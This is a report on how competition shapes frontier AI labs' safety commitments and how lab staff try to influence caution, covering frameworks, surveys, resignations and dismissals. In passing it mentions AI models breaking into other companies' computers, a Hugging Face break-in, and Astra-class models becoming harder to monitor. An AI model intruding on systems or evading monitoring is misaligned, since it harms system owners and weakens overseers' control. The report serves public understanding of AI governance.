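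Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose one company's careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%. A second company then relaxes its safeguards and adds half a percentage point, which looks minor next to 5%. If three more companies do the same, the risk reaches 7%, even though each addition looks less serious than the last when compared with the growing total. Under its third condition, OpenAI must remain more careful than the worst company, but how far its safeguards can fall still depends on how careless that company is.

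Among the other frameworks, Anthropic's is the clearest current example of commitments that depend on competitors. Since February 2026, its main promises to delay a model have depended on how far ahead Anthropic is and how careful its rivals are. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from their pledges, but in its main findings it does not identify a clause about rivals in either company's framework. One reviewer nonetheless thought that "all the developers" had accepted the same principle: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

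In August 2026, when Astra seemed likely to reach "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework, OpenAI tightened its security, although it had an obvious chance to loosen its rules. It did not mention rivals' safeguards. However, it was late in revising the framework. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached that level and still linked to the April 2025 version.

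### Signs of restraint

Companies have also held back in ways the July index was too early to record. OpenAI slowed its training in August, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. In late September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that GPT-6.1 would probably be delayed.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that the index does not cover, deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, worse at hacking. According to The Next Web, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

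Moonshot made a real sacrifice by giving up ability its customers might pay for, but it gave up about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model. That model had scored 33%, and the new one gained 48 points instead of 57.5. Moonshot also published the new model's weights in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now try to train the missing knowledge back in.

That month OpenAI published a record of the pretraining loss of its base models, which it had tested on its own code. This was a step towards openness more than restraint. A lower loss means that a model predicts text better. METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025.

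The release showed outsiders this acceleration more directly than they could otherwise have seen it, and governments need such information to judge how quickly to act. But it did not commit OpenAI to slowing down, and impressive progress also appeals to investors. The release could lead rivals either to speed up or to slow down, which is consistent with economic models of racing.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also from November, involved more companies but required little of them. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the document had no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

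The Seoul commitments had no common limits either, but each company agreed to set its own and to stop if it could not stay below them. In that respect the Paris Call is a step back. The promise to share alerts could still be useful, because a fault in one company's model may be present in others.

Companies have become more willing to support a joint pause. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said that the industry should be able to slow down or pause, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. No company offered to pause first, and according to the Future of Life Institute, every offer to pause depends on several well-funded companies in different countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify.

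### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Competition is only one possible reason for these changes. Models also became far more capable, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. The public grew more worried as bereaved families sued AI companies over chatbots that had allegedly encouraged suicide. Governments began to intervene, and in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release.

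Companies could weaken their safety promises even without competitive pressure. A company may withdraw a pledge to pause simply because its own model is nearing the danger level, where the pledge would begin to restrict it. California law also gives large developers a reason to remove any promise they might break, because it requires them to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

But the legal explanation has weaknesses. OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals months before California passed that law. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents to meet legal requirements, so their voluntary policies could have stayed stricter than the law. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May.

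OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their rivals' conduct into their rules, which is direct evidence that competition affects how the rules are worded. Even so, a company may find it more comfortable to blame careless rivals than to admit that safety costs too much. The wording also doesn't show whether competition has changed how carefully companies test their models.

A rival's surprise release offers a better test. Suppose a company unexpectedly releases a much stronger coding model, and over the next six months, labs that earn most of their money from coding cut their safety testing from 40 days per model to 25, while labs with little coding business cut theirs from 38 to 33. The second group's cut suggests that the first group would have cut about 5 days anyway, so competition may explain the other 10.

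This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If the coding labs also had more dangerous models or faced stricter laws, it would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of competition. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing labs whose models were equally close to a danger level, or by including developers too small for the new laws to cover. To separate competition from public alarm, they could study a frightening incident that gave no rival a better product, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. If labs tested for longer after such incidents but for less time after rivals' releases, alarm and competition would be having opposite effects on testing.

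There are few frontier labs and few true surprises, so a single unusual company could determine the result. Testing time is an imperfect measure, because a lab with better tools might test faster without testing less. OpenAI, for example, has built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Researchers would also need to know how many planned tests a lab skipped and whether any test result changed the release.

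Existing studies do not compare safety behaviour under stronger and weaker competition. The AI Safety Index periodically grades companies but does not link changes in their grades to rivals' releases. Neither Frimpong's study of companies nor Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment included a group that faced little competition. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. If those auditors recorded when each test began and ended, researchers could start to measure how testing time changes after a rival's release.

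## What do researchers want, and how far can they change what their employers do?

Outsiders have no reliable measure of what frontier lab staff as a whole think about safety and speed. A very large survey of AI researchers mostly reached people in universities, and the best-known statement by lab employees records only the views of those who chose to sign it. Staff have helped change some of their employers' political positions, but the evidence that they have slowed the building of models is much weaker.

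### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had recently posted AI papers online. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 authors and obtained 4,260 usable responses. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

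When an open question asked people what one thing worried them most about AI, no single worry dominated. About 11% of the answers concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, the danger of advanced AI causing human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe.

People can take a danger seriously without ranking it first, so the 3% figure for existential risk is easy to misread. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, but is nearly certain that AI will spread false news, may well name false news. In 2022 the research project AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers for a probability instead. The typical answer was 5%, rising to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.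 O'Donovan and colleagues distrust such questions because they treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. But their own survey splits related fears into separate categories, with 4% of answers concerning alignment and control and 2% concerning advanced AI. Adding existential risk brings the total to about 9% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories.

The survey is weak evidence about frontier labs. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest included government staff as well as company employees. Only about 4% of those invited gave a usable response, and they answered two years before AI models began breaking into other companies' computers.

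Company researchers were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype or jobs as their main worry. But they agreed with academics more than with their own industry about training data. 43% of them wanted companies to train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics. A majority of all respondents thought that the technology industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research.

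The writer Jasmine Sun has gone to lab staff's parties and conferences and interviewed them off the record. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with Sun, said that many AI researchers expect mass job losses and some think their technology might kill everyone, yet they keep building it. People may share beliefs in private that they would hide from an employer, but private conversations can't show how common those beliefs are.

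### What 1,171 signatures mean

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that once AI automates AI research, it could advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that a slowdown would be possible if the world needed one, but they did not call for a pause.

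They gave competition as their reason, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The tools they asked for could let each lab check that its rivals were slowing down too, which is the assurance that firms need in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division signed the statement, so ordinary employees who joined them were hardly defying management and took little risk. The request was also mild enough for people with different fears to support. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race", while Edward Hughes of the company Inherent wanted time to understand how AI would change society.

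A count of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agree with a statement, because those who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen it, or thought it too weak. The 1,171 signatories would be 23% of the companies' eligible employees if there were 5,000 of them, but 6% if there were 20,000. Nolan later gave a total of more than 1,300, and by October the count for OpenAI alone was 394. These numbers do show that concern about speed extends far beyond a few safety teams.

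### How staff can put pressure on a lab

Employees can try to persuade their managers in private, which is the least risky option for them. The interviews at technology companies showed that safety reviewers have little authority over launches, but senior researchers can also talk to executives directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, did not find this very effective. New York Magazine interviewed him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an October 2026 article. According to a Chinese account of the interviews, Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), he recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing, and then doing practically nothing.

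Kokotajlo also helped organise a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked the companies to accept open criticism and not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

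Kokotajlo said in a New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, that several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

Former employees also had money at stake. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, OpenAI told him that he could keep the shares he had already earned only if he promised not to disparage the company. He refused to sign, and Huxiu reports that he kept his shares in the end. Because of such agreements, outsiders can't tell whether former staff who stay silent have no complaints or have promised not to voice them.

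Researchers with scarce skills can also put pressure on their employer by threatening to leave for a rival. OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023 to bring back Sam Altman against the wishes of the board, which was supposed to protect the mission, so staff pressure does not always favour caution.

An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. But threatening to leave probably gives researchers less influence over safety than over pay. Any rich rival can match a salary, but few are clearly more careful, and a researcher who joins one of them helps it develop AI faster.

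### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He had trained models for about three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully understood the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were determined to get there first because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The post had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

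The response from Coxon's former colleagues was more unusual than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously staff took the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. It is much harder for a company to dismiss a departing researcher's warning as a personal grievance when its own head of alignment science supports it.

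The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed no private information about either company (both quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anyone who wants a regulator to act could reasonably object to the lack of specifics, since nobody can investigate a general fear. But Coxon was objecting to a strategy that Anthropic defends in public, so there may have been no hidden misconduct to reveal.

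He told New York Magazine that he made up his mind after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the following year. He recalled that some of those involved no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time. He had assumed that all of society would take AI seriously as superintelligence came closer.

Jeff Wu, another of the eight, worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic. He thought the two companies justified the same behaviour in opposite ways: OpenAI stressed AI's enormous benefits and played down the most extreme risks, whereas Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to believe that its competitors were irresponsible. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was more concerned about how people would cope with losing their work. All eight had already left when they spoke, so the interviews don't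 show how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

### What staff have changed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. This is good evidence of influence, because he reversed a specific decision that particular people had opposed. But it was a small concession, since the donation would have been less than a thousandth of the value of the OpenAI stake he disclosed at the Musk trial.

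OpenAI's change of position on state laws matters more. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, welcoming the internal debate but saying that the company's policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Curi's sources offered a third explanation, that executives had come to regard some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three could be true. Comparing OpenAI's positions with those of a company that faced the same public mood but had a quieter staff would help to distinguish their effects.

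On 12 September, five days after Coxon resigned, Altman made another concession by promising independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The timing suggests that pressure from researchers may have helped, but METR had also published its detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in about two weeks earlier, and Anthropic was moving in the same direction.

Nolan describes the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer as partly a response to their employees' concerns. The companies pointed to the break-ins, which would have been enough reason to pause. OpenAI's employees may have made it more careful about how it trained models, but the company told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

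Researchers' influence also has critics outside the labs. One person close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company had stopped leading on policy. A White House official, however, praised OpenAI as a partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A few hundred well-paid scientists are not accountable to voters, so their power over a lab is not obviously more legitimate than their employers', even when they use it to promote caution.

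### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the week of 1 October 2026, the day The Wall Street Journal broke the news. Some accounts date the dismissals to 9 October, but that is when OpenAI published a second statement, after the three had released an open letter. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers that statement.

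Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI first said that its investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company later described a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not publish the details.

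The researchers gave their side in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and in posts on X:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been recruiting for the executive with permission, and had later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
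- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means that people can read a model's written reasoning and spot signs of trouble. He said that senior leaders knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

They also denied leaking information to a news site that had reported on Astra's design and the difficulty of monitoring it. They wrote that the article had damaged their own work.

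The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while they were carrying it out, so they could have followed the company's usual practice and still have broken a new procedure. OpenAI has good reason to control information about unreleased models and may have to keep personnel matters private, but it is asking outsiders to take its word for the most serious part of its case.

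Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Someone who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid METR altogether. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the company was right to dismiss them. Those they addressed included the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release.

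OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz summarised the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher the company had dismissed. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a critical internal memo. OpenAI had not publicly responded more than a week after he gave his account, so the evidence in that case also comes mainly from one side.

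### David Robinson's complaint

Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had helped write the company's safety framework and had led the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Huxiu. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method guarantees occasional failures and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

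Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". But he and his colleagues moved from one launch to the next with little time to consider fundamental changes. OpenAI responded that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

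Robinson's essay is more useful than most resignation letters because it describes a way of working that outsiders could check, for example by asking how many days a safety team has between launches, or how many separate safeguards would have to fail before a model under test could reach the internet. It also suggests that persuasion inside a lab may fail even when nobody opposes it, because managers who agree that this way of working is dangerous still have another model to launch.

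### Do the worried people leave?

If worried researchers are more likely to resign, their departures could leave a lab with a less worried staff. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI employees who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Hiring may change a fast-growing lab even more than resignations do, though resignations attract more attention. In an invented example, a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of them worried. It doubles in size in a year, and only 10% of the recruits are worried, perhaps because worried people refuse to apply. If nobody leaves, the worried share falls from 30% to 20%. If 30% of the worried staff and 10% of the others also leave, and the lab replaces them with similar recruits, the share falls to about 16%. Recruitment accounts for most of that drop.

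Some worried employees left OpenAI, but others stayed. Two years after Goldman's article, hundreds of the company's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement was easy to sign and the company had grown, so the number does not prove that a larger share of staff were worried. People also change their minds while they stay. A few hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). When Coxon himself started, his work had felt to him much like any other mathematical research.

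Many researchers who leave a lab join another one. Jan Leike and Wu went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Korbak went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Such moves change where worried people work in the industry, but not how many of them there are. They may have contributed to the difference Coxon noticed between the two companies, although he had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

At Anthropic, who leaves may depend on a different belief, about whether staying ahead is the right answer to the danger. Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh doubted that it was, though they did not complain that their colleagues ignored the danger. If people with that doubt tend to resign, Anthropic could lose those most likely to question the race and still have a staff who fear extinction. A survey that asked only about fear would not detect that loss.

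A lab could test for both effects by asking all its staff the same anonymous questions every year. It could then compare the earlier answers of people who later left with those of people who stayed. A difference between the groups would be evidence of selection, while a change in the answers of those who stayed would show that they had changed their minds. Roach and Sauermann's startup study took a similar approach.

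### The case for staying

A worried researcher who resigns may leave the job to someone less careful. Insiders also learn of problems first and have access to the models. Korbak, for example, helped find out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, which he could not easily have done from outside. Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon more effectively as employees than they could have if they had quit too.

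This argument is stronger for safety researchers than for people like Coxon. The lab loses some of its ability to prevent harm when a safety researcher leaves, whereas losing a capabilities researcher mainly slows it down. But capabilities researchers may have more influence while they stay, because the lab most needs their work.

Kokotajlo calls the usual reason for staying at a lab a "moral debt". People plan to gain power and credibility now and use them for good later. But they gain that power by advancing a technology they consider dangerous, and as long as a competitor remains, they always have a reason to postpone the good. Coxon adds that staying can help people cope with feeling powerless, since watching the next model being trained makes them feel closer to controlling it.

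Researchers who say they stay to influence their employers are easier to believe if they can name a decision they changed and if they decided beforehand what would make them leave. Otherwise, they can keep revising their conditions for leaving as those conditions come close to being met, much as Anthropic relaxed some of its safety rules shortly before they would have applied.

Some former employees have found a position between the two. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, founded AVERI, an independent auditing organisation, because he thought companies should not assess their own work. An auditor can criticise a lab without risking a salary or shares from it, but still needs the lab's permission to see its models and records. The dismissed researchers' first request in their letter was that OpenAI keep its promise to let auditors in.
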